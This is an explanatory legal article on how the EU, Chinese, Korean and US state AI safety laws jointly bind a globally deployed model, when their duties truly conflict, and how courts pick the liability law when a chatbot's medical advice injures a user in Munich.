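# Resolving conflicting national AI safety requirements for globally deployed models

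## How several countries' laws come to bind one model, and when they clash

Companies that build large AI models usually offer the same model to users in many countries. Governments have begun to regulate these models for safety, and their laws differ on what a model may output, who must test it, and what the company must report or publish. No international rule ranks one country's AI law above another's, so a company can owe duties to several governments for a single model. Countries have faced the same problem in older fields such as data protection, finance and product safety, and have developed ways to handle it, including court rules on which country's law applies and treaties under which states accept each other's test certificates. How useful each of these is for AI depends on the kind of conflict it has to settle.

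The *developer* of a model is the company that trains it and puts it on the market (the "provider" in the EU's AI Act). A *frontier model* is one of the most capable of its time. Lawmakers usually identify such models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. *Behaviour requirements* govern what a model may output or do. *Evaluation requirements* govern who tests the model and how. *Disclosure requirements* govern what the developer must publish or report to an authority.

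### One model, many regulators

A hypothetical company in San Francisco, with yearly revenue of $2 billion, trains a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It releases the model to the public in every country on the same day, through a chatbot and a programming interface that other firms use to build their own products.

California's frontier law binds the company because it develops its model there. The EU's AI Act binds it because it offers the model on the EU market, and South Korea's AI Basic Act binds it because people in Korea use the model. New York's and Illinois's laws will also bind it from 1 January 2027. China's rules on generative AI would apply too if the company opened its service to the public on the mainland, but American models released "worldwide" are often not offered in China. OpenAI, for example, withdrew from the country in 2024, according to Fritz and Giardini, who run the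 Digital Policy Alert, a Swiss-based project that tracks digital regulation.

Each of these governments is acting within its authority when it legislates for a company in San Francisco. Lawyers divide that authority, called jurisdiction, into three powers, each with different limits.

Jurisdiction to make rules ("prescriptive" jurisdiction) is the widest kind. A state may regulate conduct on its territory, conduct of its own nationals and companies, and, as most states now accept, conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. Several states can hold this power over the same act. Jurisdiction to hear cases ("adjudicative" jurisdiction) is a court's power over a particular defendant. A German court may be able to hear a Munich user's claim against the San Francisco company, but which country's law it applies is a separate question.

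Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel, for example by searching an office, seizing money or shutting off a service. This power is almost entirely limited to a state's own territory. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without a rule permitting it. A European official therefore cannot enter a data centre in Oregon and demand to test a model. Courts in most countries also decline to collect fines for foreign governments.

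Governments can apply their rules to foreign developers far more easily than they can enforce them abroad, so they often rely on controlling access to their own market. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their availability in the EU and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, wherever the company has its headquarters, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission can also fine developers for refusing a request for information.

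Article 54 of the EU AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2025, also requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint a local representative by written mandate before placing a general-purpose model on the market. The representative checks that the developer has drawn up the technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years, and answers reasoned requests from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Office may deal with the representative instead of the developer. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the law, it must end the mandate and tell the Office why. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models.

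### The hook in each law

A hook is the fact that brings a model or its developer under a given law. Its exact wording determines what a developer could change to fall outside that law.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act lets the Act apply to firms outside the EU in two ways. First, it covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, meaning makes it available there for the first time, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". Second, it covers developers and business users of AI *systems* outside the EU where "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". A system is a model plus whatever makes it usable, such as a chat interface. If a firm in Zurich runs a hiring tool and sends its rankings to an employer in Lyon, the Act applies to the firm even if it never offered the tool in the EU. By its wording, this second provision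 does not extend to the underlying model itself. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act in 2026 but kept both provisions.

Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers disagree about models that a developer uses only inside its own company. The Act's copyright provisions, however, can apply to training that took place before the model reached the market. *A Practical Guide to the Extraterritorial Reach of the AI Act*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, points to recital 106, under which developers must respect EU copyright law regardless of where they trained the model. A recital guides the reading of a law and creates no duty by itself, but Article 53, which is binding, requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law. If a company scraped its training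 data in California years ago, that scraping may therefore matter when it enters the European market.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not cover institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. If a foreign service reaches mainland users and breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, can have other bodies block it.

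South Korea's AI Basic Act covers AI activities that affect the domestic market or users in Korea, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains. Foreign companies must also name a representative if they meet any one of three thresholds listed by the US International Trade Administration: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million), or an average of one million daily users in Korea over three months. The invented company in San Francisco, with $2 billion in revenue, meets the first.

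The three American state laws are similar but differ in when they apply. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New ...". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses nearly the same words in the section requiring large developers to file a statement with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a model there. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has no territorial clause. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold, without specifying where.

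Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads the California, New York and Illinois laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which includes practically every major frontier developer in the world. That seems right for New York and Illinois but is less certain for California, whose courts presume that a state statute does not apply outside the state unless the legislature showed that it meant otherwise. This doubt might help a company in Paris or Hangzhou, but not one that trains its models in San Francisco.

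A developer can avoid the Chinese measures by refusing customers in mainland China. If it never offers its model in the EU, it also avoids the EU rules that apply to models offered there. But EU law can also apply when a model's output is used in the EU, and this is harder for the developer to control because someone else may bring the output there. A law that applies where a model is developed binds the developer for as long as it keeps its laboratory there, whichever markets it leaves.

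### What each law demands

The table gives the main duties on a large developer and their dates, as they stand in December 2026.

| Law | Behaviour | Evaluation | Disclosure | In effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Mitigate systemic risks; mark synthetic output in machine-readable form | Developer runs model evaluations, including adversarial tests; Commission may run its own | Technical documentation; public summary of training data; serious-incident reports | Model duties 2 Aug 2025; Commission's enforcement powers 2 Aug 2026 |
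| China, Interim Measures | Prevent banned content, such as incitement to subversion or ethnic discrimination; label certain output | Security assessment for services able to sway public opinion | Filing of algorithms; explanation of training data to inspectors | 15 Aug 2023 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Give notice of AI use and label generated output; protect users of models at or above 10²⁶ operations | Risk-management plan over the life cycle, at or above 10²⁶ | Report on results to the science ministry | 22 Jan 2026 |
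| California, SB 53 | No rule on particular outputs; developer must follow its own safety framework | Framework must cover risk assessment and the use of outside assessors | Public framework and release reports; incident reports and internal-use risk summaries to the state | 1 Jan 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As California | As California | As California, plus a filed statement of ownership and contacts | 1 Jan 2027 |
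| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | As California | As California, plus a yearly independent audit | As New York, plus the redacted audit report | 1 Jan 2027; framework and audit 1 Jan 2028 |

The behaviour column is sparse for the American states because their laws regulate model behaviour indirectly. California requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come through help with mass-casualty weapons, through cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or through a model's escape from control. The law largely leaves the developer to decide in its framework what the model must refuse to do, and the Attorney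 General enforces compliance with that framework.

The Korean entries combine descriptions from several lawyers' guides. Eichen, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, divides the law into three tracks: transparency for generative and "high-impact" AI, safety duties for frontier models, and wider governance duties for systems in sensitive fields. Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, describes the first track as advance notice to users and labelling. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from the science ministry's notice on the act's implementing decree, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) by the law firm Cooley, which expected further rules to fill in the details.

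Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's date comes from an amendment the governor signed on 27 March 2026. Illinois does not delay the duty to publish a report with each new model, so that duty appears to begin in January 2027, a year before the duty to have a framework. *Patchwork vs Framework* (Bowen and Lölfing, 2026) describes a political agreement of May 2026 under which the EU's duty to mark synthetic output applies from 2 August 2026, though generative systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to comply.

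The laws also do not cover the same models. The EU's heavier duties begin at 10²⁵ training operations, or when the Commission designates a model, while the American states and Korea set the threshold at 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore subject to the full European duties but none of the frontier duties in California, New York, Illinois or Korea. Crowell & Moring count only a handful of models above 10²⁶ in 2026 and cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

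### When two laws clash

Whether two laws conflict depends on what a developer can actually do. Let set *A* be all the ways of running the business that satisfy law *A*, and set *B* all the ways that satisfy law *B*. The two sets can be related in three ways.

One set may lie wholly inside the other (*A* ⊆ *B*). Then everything that satisfies the stricter law *A* also satisfies *B*, so the developer only has to follow *A*. The American state laws come close to this. New York's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles ten matters, from risk thresholds to the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that make up the model). California's must describe how the developer "approaches" the same ten, so a framework good enough for New York should pass in California. Illinois adds an audit, which *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026),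 by the law firm DLA Piper, treats as the one prominent difference among three otherwise very similar laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "a de facto national compliance standard". This is fair on substance, but a statement filed in New York does not count as filed in Illinois, and the deadlines for reporting incidents also differ.

The sets may also overlap without either containing the other. A developer can then satisfy both laws, but obeying one is not enough for the other. The EU's and California's laws overlap in this way. The EU requires a summary of training data and a copyright policy, which California's frontier law does not. California requires developers to give its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using a model internally, and no European filing replaces these. A company can do all of this, but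 it costs more and multiplies the penalties for a mistake. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), a survey of more than 40 regulatory documents, includes the warning that a single AI decision can violate several regulations at once.

The sets may also share nothing (*A* ∩ *B* = ∅), so whatever the developer does breaks at least one of the two laws. This is a *true conflict*, the only one of the three relations in which effort and money do not help the developer comply with both laws.

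The comparison assumes that the developer wants to stay in both markets. If leaving a market counted as compliance, the developer could technically resolve almost every conflict by withdrawing from one country, but residents there would lose the model.

With more than two laws, checking them in pairs is not enough. Suppose three countries each keep a list of approved auditors. The first accepts Ash and Birch, the second Birch and Cole, and the third Ash and Cole. Any two countries have an auditor in common. But if each law also allows only one outside auditor to see an unreleased model, no auditor satisfies all three. A developer that has checked Europe against California, and California against Korea, has not shown that it can obey all three.

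A country's legal system usually settles in advance which of its laws prevails in a true conflict. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (displaces) it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. It has no such clause for foreign law, so a developer that cites a foreign obligation as a reason not to comply will find no support in the statute's text. SB 53's duties are "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law", and New York's law uses the same wording.

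### Conduct that can differ from country to country

An empty overlap doesn't prevent compliance if the developer can behave differently in each country. Such conduct is *divisible*. Suppose law *A* restricts only *x*₁, what the developer does in country 1, and law *B* restricts only *x*₂, what it does in country 2. If the developer can choose the two separately, it needs *x*₁ to lie in *A* and *x*₂ to lie in *B*, which is possible whenever each law can be obeyed on its own, even if the two sets have nothing in common. If the conduct is indivisible, then *x*₁ = *x*₂, and a single choice has to lie in both sets.

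A developer can vary output filters, labels, user warnings and account availability by country, at least roughly, by tying them to the user's location. It cannot vary a training run this way, because training happens once and every copy of the model carries the results. It also cannot vary weights it has released for download or a document on a public website.

A developer that can vary a model's behavior by country avoids a conflict only if law *A* also does not apply to *x*₂. If a government requires that a model never give a certain answer to anyone anywhere, filtering that answer for its own residents does not meet the requirement, however well the filter works. The wider a country's rules reach, the fewer conflicts a developer can avoid by varying its conduct between countries.

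Conflicting requirements can be easy to meet when they concern a model's behaviour. China's measures require chatbot providers to prevent content that incites subversion of state power. If another country forbade chatbots to refuse lawful questions about politics, no single policy for answering some questions would satisfy both governments. The developer could still comply with both laws by filtering answers only in China, provided each government cares only about its own users. Building the filter would be an engineering problem, and also a moral one for a company that would rather not build it.

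Conflicts over evaluation are harder to resolve. Suppose one country requires its public testing institute to examine a model before release, but the country where the developer trains the model forbids the developer from handing unreleased models to foreign agencies. No form of handover would satisfy the first government without breaking the second country's law. The dispute over British access to unreleased American models concerns this kind of access. Delaying release in the first country would help only if its law applies to release there rather than to release anywhere.

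The least obvious conflict concerns disclosure and arises from the text of the American laws. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework and, with each new model, summaries of its risk assessments. The developer may redact passages that would reveal its trade secrets, weaken its cybersecurity, or endanger the public or American national security, as well as passages that federal or state law forbids it to publish. Foreign law is not on the list, and the lists in New York and Illinois have the same gap. Suppose another country's secrecy law forbids the company to publish the results of a test it ran with that country's government. The company's website shows the same page in California and abroad, so the company cannot publish the results in one place and withhold them in the other. If the passage is also a trade secret or a danger to public safety, a listed exception resolves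 the conflict. Otherwise the conflict is real but narrow, and the legislature could remove it by adding a few words about foreign law to the clause.

### Most reported conflicts are duplication or cost

Measured this way, much of what companies and their lawyers report as conflict is only a case of overlapping sets. Bowen and Lölfing, writing for businesses that operate on both sides of the Atlantic, name three structural challenges. The same system can fall into different legal categories in the EU and the US. European law demands much of the work before a product reaches the market, while American state laws mostly act afterwards. And the two sides rely on different technical standards. Bowen and Lölfing say that no single process will satisfy both regimes, and they conclude that companies need parallel compliance tracks, with shared inputs where possible. Running two processes is expensive,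 but it allows a company to satisfy both regimes.

Fritz and Giardini saw a similar pattern in a wider sample. They coded 11 national AI rulebooks paragraph by paragraph against 70 regulatory requirements, and found that governments that endorse the same principles write different rules to implement them. To secure fairness, China and the EU both have rules on discrimination and data protection, but China adds content moderation and the EU adds human oversight. A company can do both, but after an incident it may have to send several notices, with different contents and deadlines, to different authorities. Fritz and Giardini object that this takes staff away from repairing the damage.

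Firms also complain about uncertainty. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, report that firms do not know which of the many frameworks and standards to follow, and that those working across borders cannot always tell whether a subnational rule applies to them. Such a firm may fear a conflict when a careful reading of each law's scope would show that only one applies.

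Duplication is so common because most of the duties in the table set minimums for the risks a developer must assess, the facts it must publish and the incidents it must report. A developer can satisfy two minimums by meeting the stricter one or, where they differ in kind, by doing both. A true conflict arises only when one law requires what another prohibits. Apart from bans on content, safety statutes contain few prohibitions that could create such a conflict. More come from laws with other purposes, such as official secrecy, data protection and export control. The US government used export control in its June 2026 order on two Anthropic models.

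Compliance costs can still cause much of the harm that a conflict between laws would if they drive companies out of a market. Fritz and Giardini argue that this already happens, and that small firms suffer most because they have the least to spend on compliance. Their examples, from 2024, only partly support this. Meta delayed its AI tools in the EU over regulatory concerns, which fits their argument. But by their own account, Apple held back its AI features there because of antitrust rules, so its decision is little evidence about the effect of safety laws. Nobody seems to have counted how many developers have stayed out of a country because its safety requirements differed from those at home, rather than because of its competition law, privacy law or politics.

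## How courts choose the applicable law when a model causes harm

Besides regulators, people harmed by a model can hold its developer to a country's law by suing. The court then has to decide which country's liability rules to use. Courts have long faced this question in disputes over shipping, road accidents and faulty goods. They answer it using *private international law*, the rules that determine whether a court may hear a cross-border dispute between private parties, which country's law it applies, and whether courts elsewhere enforce the judgment.

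Suppose the San Francisco company's chatbot tells a user in Munich that she can safely take two medicines together. She takes them, suffers internal bleeding and spends a week in hospital. She wants compensation from the company, which runs the model on servers in Oregon and has met all its duties under California's SB 53.

### Bringing the developer before a German court

The EU's main rules on jurisdiction, in the Brussels I bis Regulation, generally apply only when the defendant is domiciled in a member state. Benvenuti contrasts this limit with the much wider reach of the EU's digital laws in *Private International Law as a Means to Project EU Digital Values Abroad*. Fossati explains in *AI Systems and Product Liability in the EU* that when the defendant is domiciled elsewhere, each member state applies its own national jurisdiction rules.

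The user in Munich can sue in a German court on two grounds. Germany's Code of Civil Procedure allows an injured person to sue where a tort (a civil wrong other than a breach of contract) took place, and German courts count the place of the injury. Under an exception in Brussels I bis, consumers may also sue over a contract in their home courts, wherever the company is, if it directed its business at their country. Henckel (2023), in *Issues of conflicting laws*, notes that a website does not meet this test just by being accessible there. The EU's Court of Justice looks for signs that the company meant to trade there, such as the language and currency it uses. A chatbot with a German interface and prices in euros should meet the test. Some American developers also serve Europeans through an Irish subsidiary, and the ordinary EU rules cover a claim against that subsidiary.

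### Contract, tort or reputation

Next the court has to characterise the claim, which means deciding what kind of claim it is. The user accepted the company's terms of use, so she has a contract with it. If she argues that the service was worse than the company promised, the EU's Rome I Regulation on contracts determines the applicable law. Under Rome I the company's choice of Californian law is valid, but it cannot deprive her of the protection of German consumer rules.

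If she argues instead that the company broke a general duty not to injure people, her claim is non-contractual. In *Wikingerhof*, a 2020 case about jurisdiction, the Court of Justice treated a claim as contractual when a judge has to interpret the contract to decide whether the defendant acted lawfully. A judge does not have to interpret the terms of use to decide whether a company may sell a dangerous product.

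Different rules apply if the chatbot damages her reputation. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007), which lawyers call Rome II, determines the applicable law for torts in every member state except Denmark, but it excludes violations of privacy and defamation. If the model invented a criminal record for her, the German court would use Germany's own rule. That rule starts from the law of the place where the defendant acted, probably California, though she can insist on German law if she asks early in the case. The Dutch civil code extends Rome II to such claims, according to Henckel, and Dutch courts apply the law of the place where the victim has the centre of her interests. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2025) concludes that there is now a "critical mass of arguments" for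 considering an end to the exclusion. The exclusion is a bigger problem than it was in 2007 because chatbots now invent facts about real people.

### The fact that ties the claim to a country

A *connecting factor* is a fact that links a dispute to one country's law, such as the place of an injury. Rome II lists several for the medicine case, in a fixed order.

The court first checks whether the parties have validly agreed on which law applies. Under Article 14, businesses can agree with each other beforehand on the law for a tort claim if they negotiate the agreement freely, but a consumer can agree only after the harm has happened. The Californian clause in the terms of use therefore has no direct effect on the user's claim. The court then checks under Article 4(2) whether both sides have their habitual residence in the same country. They do not, because the company runs its affairs from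 San Francisco.

The court then turns to Article 5, on product liability, and goes through three countries in order:

1. the country where the injured person lived when the damage occurred;
2. the country where she acquired the product;
3. the country where the damage occurred.

The court applies the law of the first country on this list in which the company marketed the product. The company sells its chatbot in Germany, so German law applies at the first step. The location of the servers makes no difference.

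Article 4(1), the general rule for torts, would give the same result because it applies the law of the country where the direct damage occurs. The two rules can give different results when people travel. If the user had asked her question and fallen ill on holiday in Turkey, Article 5 would still lead to German law, but Article 4(1) would lead to Turkish law.

The applicable law can depend on whether a model is a product, a term Rome II does not define. Henckel reads the term together with the EU's product liability rules, and Poesen, in *Jigsaw Pieces Falling into Place*, reaches a similar view from the history of Rome II. The newest version of the EU's product liability rules expressly covers software. In France and six other member states, the 1973 Hague convention on product liability takes precedence over Rome II. That convention was written for physical goods, and lawyers are unsure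 whether it extends to AI.

The result under Article 5 depends mostly on where the product was "marketed", a term Rome II does not define either. Poesen argues that a company markets a product in a country by putting it into the stream of commerce there, even without advertising. Fossati observes that software anyone can download is arguably on the market everywhere, and that its maker could hardly claim not to have foreseen this. Foreseeability matters because Article 5 applies the law of the defendant's own country if the defendant could not reasonably foresee that the product would be on sale where the user lives. A developer that blocks German accounts can make that argument about Germany much more convincingly than one that never considered the country. Developers can therefore choose, to some extent, which liability laws they face by choosing their markets.

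The company's one remaining argument is that Californian law applies under Article 5(2), which allows a court to depart from the list if the case is "manifestly more closely connected" with another country. An existing contract between the parties can establish that connection, so the company could point to its terms of use. The argument would probably fail, because almost everything else in the case happened in Munich and the Commission warned when it proposed Rome II in 2003 that this route must not deprive consumers of protection they would otherwise have.

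Public policy does not help the company either. Article 26 lets a court refuse to apply a foreign rule that is manifestly incompatible with the basic values of its own legal system, but here the applicable law is German. Article 26 might help a Berlin developer sued in Berlin by a user living in Texas. Article 5 could make Texan law apply, and the court could then refuse to award excessive punitive damages.

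### What obeying Californian law is worth

The company will still argue that it did everything California required. Under Article 17 of Rome II, a court assessing the company's conduct must take account of the rules of safety and conduct in force where and when the event that gave rise to the liability happened, but only "as a matter of fact" and as far as is appropriate.

Suppose, for example, that two people who live in Germany collide while driving in England. German law decides whether one owes the other money, because they share a country of residence. But the judge uses English traffic rules to understand what a careful driver would have done there, so keeping to the left would not count as careless.

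In the Munich case, the event giving rise to liability presumably took place in California, where the company designed the model and decided to release it. (In *Kainz*, a 2014 case about jurisdiction, the Court of Justice located this event at the place of manufacture.) A German judge may therefore consider SB 53. But that law concerns catastrophic risks and has no rule on advice about medicines. The company's publication of its safety framework is weak evidence that it took enough care over drug interactions. Even a Californian court would not treat compliance with a statutory minimum as a complete defense to a negligence claim.

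It is also doubtful how far a company that chose to sell abroad should benefit from its home rules. The driver in England had to keep to the left, but the San Francisco company could have built a more careful chatbot for Germany, or for everyone, without breaking any Californian rule. The words "in so far as is appropriate" allow the judge to take this difference into account.

Article 17 would matter more if the two sets of rules conflicted. Suppose American law required chatbots to answer every question about lawful medicines, and the German claim rested on the company's failure to refuse. The judge could treat the American duty as a fact that made the company's conduct less blameworthy, but would not have to accept it as a defence. Article 17 can also help the claimant, since a breach of Californian safety rules can support a finding of carelessness under German law.

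### Whether the AI Act overrides foreign law

An *overriding mandatory provision* is a rule that a state considers so important that its courts apply it whatever law otherwise governs the dispute. Article 16 of Rome II lets a court apply its own country's overriding rules, and Article 9 of Rome I does the same for contracts. Article 9 also allows a court to give effect to the overriding rules of the country where the parties must perform the contract, if those rules make performance unlawful.

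Some scholars put the EU AI Act in this category. Cappiello, whom Fossati cites, argues that the Act protects crucial interests and fundamental values of the EU, so its provisions should displace less protective foreign law through Article 16. Ho-Dac (2024), in *The EU AI Act and Private International Law*, finds an "international mandatory nature" in the Act's rule on its own scope. An older case, *Ingmar* (2000), supports them. A Californian company and its British sales agent had agreed that Californian law would govern their contract, but the Court of Justice held that EU rules on compensating agents applied anyway because the agent had worked in the EU.

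The argument is sound for the Act's prohibitions. The Act bans most uses of AI to infer employees' emotions at work, for example. If a German employer bought such a system under a contract governed by Californian law and then refused to install it, a German court should not order the employer to do so.

The argument helps much less in a claim for compensation. The user in Munich does not need it, because German law already applies and the AI Act is part of the law in Germany. If foreign law did apply, the Act would not give her a claim of its own. Ho-Dac points out that people can complain to a supervisory authority, but that the Act gives them no legal basis for going to court. Henckel, writing about the draft Act, took the sensible view that its scope rule decides whether its duties apply, while the ordinary rules of private international law still decide which country's liability law applies.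 A court could thus find that a developer broke the AI Act and then apply Texan law to decide whether the breach entitles anyone to money.

Article 16 also protects only the law of the court's own country. A Californian judge has no duty to treat the AI Act as overriding, and European judges are cautious about each other's mandatory rules. The leading case, *Nikiforidis* (C-135/15), concerned a teacher who worked in Germany for the Greek government under a German-law contract. Greece cut the teacher's pay under laws it passed during its debt crisis to reduce public salaries. *Reinforcing the Public Law Taboo* reports that in 2016 the Court of Justice refused to let the German court enforce those laws as overriding provisions, because Greece was neither the country of the court nor the country where the teacher worked. But the Court did not forbid German judges to take the Greek laws into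 account as facts, as they already did, *Pay Day* explains. Germany's Federal Labour Court took the laws into account in 2017 and still ruled for the teacher.

The distinction could matter to an AI company's customers. Suppose the US government bans a developer from supplying its best model abroad, and a hospital in Hamburg sues for breach of a contract governed by German law and to be performed in Germany. The German court is not allowed to apply the American ban as law. It may accept as a fact that the developer faces punishment at home if it performs, and then decide what follows under German contract law. The developer might avoid an order to supply the model but still owe damages.

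### The revised Product Liability Directive

Once the court has settled on German law, the user's chances depend in large part on rules from the EU's Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products without proof of fault. The revised version, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, whereas lawyers disagreed about whether the original 1985 directive covered standalone software. Older software stays under the 1985 directive, though a large enough update may legally make it a new product.

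The revised directive also makes defects easier to prove. Under Article 10, a court presumes that a product is defective if it doesn't meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Fossati and Poesen read these requirements to include those of the AI Act. A court can also presume a defect or its causal link to the injury when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely.

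The AI Act itself defines which foreign developers it covers, but the directive works through national law, so it applies only if private international law leads to the law of a member state. Poesen argues that the results still match, because a product on the EU market for the purposes of the Act will normally also be "marketed" there under Article 5. In his example, a system from outside the EU doses medicine in a hospital in a member state and injures a patient. If the patient lives in that state, its version of the directive applies. If the patient travelled from another member state for treatment, the later steps of Article 5 still lead to the law of the hospital's country.

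The match is weaker in marginal cases. Suppose a firm in Zurich uses its own AI system to read scans for a hospital in Freiburg, but never offers the software in the EU. The AI Act's rule on output covers the firm. It is much less clear whether the firm has marketed a product in Germany, so an injured patient may have to rely on another rule for German law to apply. The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage: injury, harm to property and loss of data. An investor who loses money on a chatbot's tip cannot recover under it. The law that applies to the investor's claim is also uncertain, because courts have not settled whether a purely financial loss happens where the money was invested, where the bank account is or where the investor lives.

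The Munich user faces two difficulties. The first is that the presumption based on safety rules helps her only if the company broke a rule meant to prevent her kind of injury. The AI Act's heavier duties for general-purpose models concern large-scale risks, so a breach of those would probably not count. The second is that advice caused her harm. In *Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product when it told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. Under the revised directive's recitals, information is still not a product. Her lawyers would argue that the chatbot is a product because it is software, and that it malfunctions when it gives dangerous answers. That seems the better argument, since the software generates the advice while a newspaper only carries it, but the Court would have to distinguish *Krone* to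 accept it.

### American and Chinese courts

The user could also sue in San Francisco. Each American state has its own rules for choosing the law in tort cases, and courts often choose separately for each issue in a case. California uses *governmental interest analysis*, which grew out of the law professor Brainerd Currie's work in the 1950s and 1960s. The court first asks whether the two laws differ on the point in dispute. If they do, it asks whether each state has a real interest in applying its own law. If both do, the court applies the law of the state whose policy would be harmed more if its law were not applied.

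California allows punitive damages to deter serious misconduct by companies operating there. German law does not allow them, mainly to protect defendants, but this defendant is not German. A court could therefore apply Californian law to punitive damages and German law to another issue, such as who has to prove the defect. Courts using this method consider the purpose of each rule, which the European rules mostly do not require. The drawback is that a developer cannot easily tell in advance which law will apply.

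Many other American states follow the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, a summary of principles that the American Law Institute published in 1971. They apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the event and the parties. Courts weigh where the injury and the conduct happened, where the parties live or do business, and where any relationship between them was centred. For personal injury, they apply the law of the place of injury unless another state has a closer relationship. In the Munich case, that would probably mean German law.

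China's statute on the law applicable to foreign-related civil relations, in force since 2011, is closer to the European model. In product liability cases, courts apply the law of the victim's habitual residence unless the victim chooses the law of the defendant's main place of business or of the place of damage. One of those two laws also applies if the defendant does no relevant business where the victim lives. Chinese courts, like European ones, apply their own country's mandatory rules directly.

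### No special rules for AI so far

None of these legal systems has a choice-of-law rule written for AI. Fossati wants the EU to adopt one. He criticises the present rules as too favourable to victims and worries that they could discourage companies from offering AI online. Yet among the possible replacements, he prefers one based on the victim's habitual residence, because it gives a single court and a single law even when several companies helped to build the AI system. For a user like the one in Munich, that reform would change little about the applicable law and would mainly make it easier to know which court can hear the case.

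Most member states told the European Commission that they had little practical experience of choice-of-law problems in AI cases, and in January 2025 it concluded that it might be too early for AI-specific amendments. Mass harm is a more pressing problem in its report. Courts locate the damage separately for each victim, so if the same bad answer injured users in 20 countries, a court hearing all their claims together might have to apply 20 different laws. Some governments suggested dividing such actions into batches by applicable law.

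The international body for these questions is the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental organisation with 93 members that drafts treaties. Its governing council told its secretariat in March 2024 to keep monitoring AI, according to an earlier HCCH report. The HCCH's *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2026) lists open questions, including how existing treaties apply to disputes over AI and how to treat automated contracts where countries regulate them differently. According to the same report, digital currencies, carbon markets and digital tokens have a higher priority for the secretariat's limited resources. In March 2026, the council extended the monitoring and asked for another report in 2027, according to the HCCH's *Conclusions & Decisions* (2026). The council would have to approve anything more ambitious, such as work on a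 new legal framework. A treaty on AI liability is therefore years away at best, and it would cover private disputes.

### Why choice of law does not settle disputes between regulators

Private international law works because courts are willing to apply foreign law. A German judge, for example, can decide a case under Texan law. Courts are mostly unwilling to do this when a government is asserting its own powers. "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another," Chief Justice John Marshall wrote for the US Supreme Court in 1825, and courts have extended the principle to taxes and, less uniformly, to other public law. Rome II similarly covers civil and commercial matters but excludes administrative ones.

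The division also applies to enforcement. If the Munich user wins €100,000, she can ask a California court to enforce the judgment under a state statute on foreign money judgments. The company can object, for instance by arguing that the German court lacked jurisdiction. If the European Commission fines the same company €10 million for the same model, it cannot use the statute, which excludes fines and other penalties.

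Regulators, unlike courts, do not choose between laws. The AI Office asks whether the AI Act covers a developer, and California's Attorney General asks the same about SB 53. Neither asks whose law ought to govern, and neither could apply the other's statute. If the Commission orders an evaluation that an American agency forbids, Rome II and the Restatement do not determine which order the developer must obey. A court may excuse a party because another government forbade it to comply, but it would do so under doctrines of comity and compulsion, which are separate from choice of law. A judgment in the Munich case would not bind the AI Office or California's Attorney General.

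Liability arguably still shapes developers' behaviour. Most of these rules lead to the law of the user's home country, so a developer that sells in Germany has to consider German standards for every German user. Courts can also order measures to prevent or stop harm, as well as award damages. Under Article 15 of Rome II, the law that governs the claim also governs these measures, within the limits of the court's own procedure. A German court could order the company to stop its chatbot from giving certain advice in Germany, which for the company's engineers would be much like a behaviour requirement. Where breaching a safety rule creates a presumption of defect, private claimants also help to enforce that rule.

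The strength of this pressure depends on how many people sue and win. The Commission can fine a company with $2 billion in revenue up to $60 million. If the average successful claim cost the company $200,000, 300 such claims would equal the maximum fine. A widely used chatbot could plausibly injure that many people, but proving 300 separate injuries is slow and expensive.

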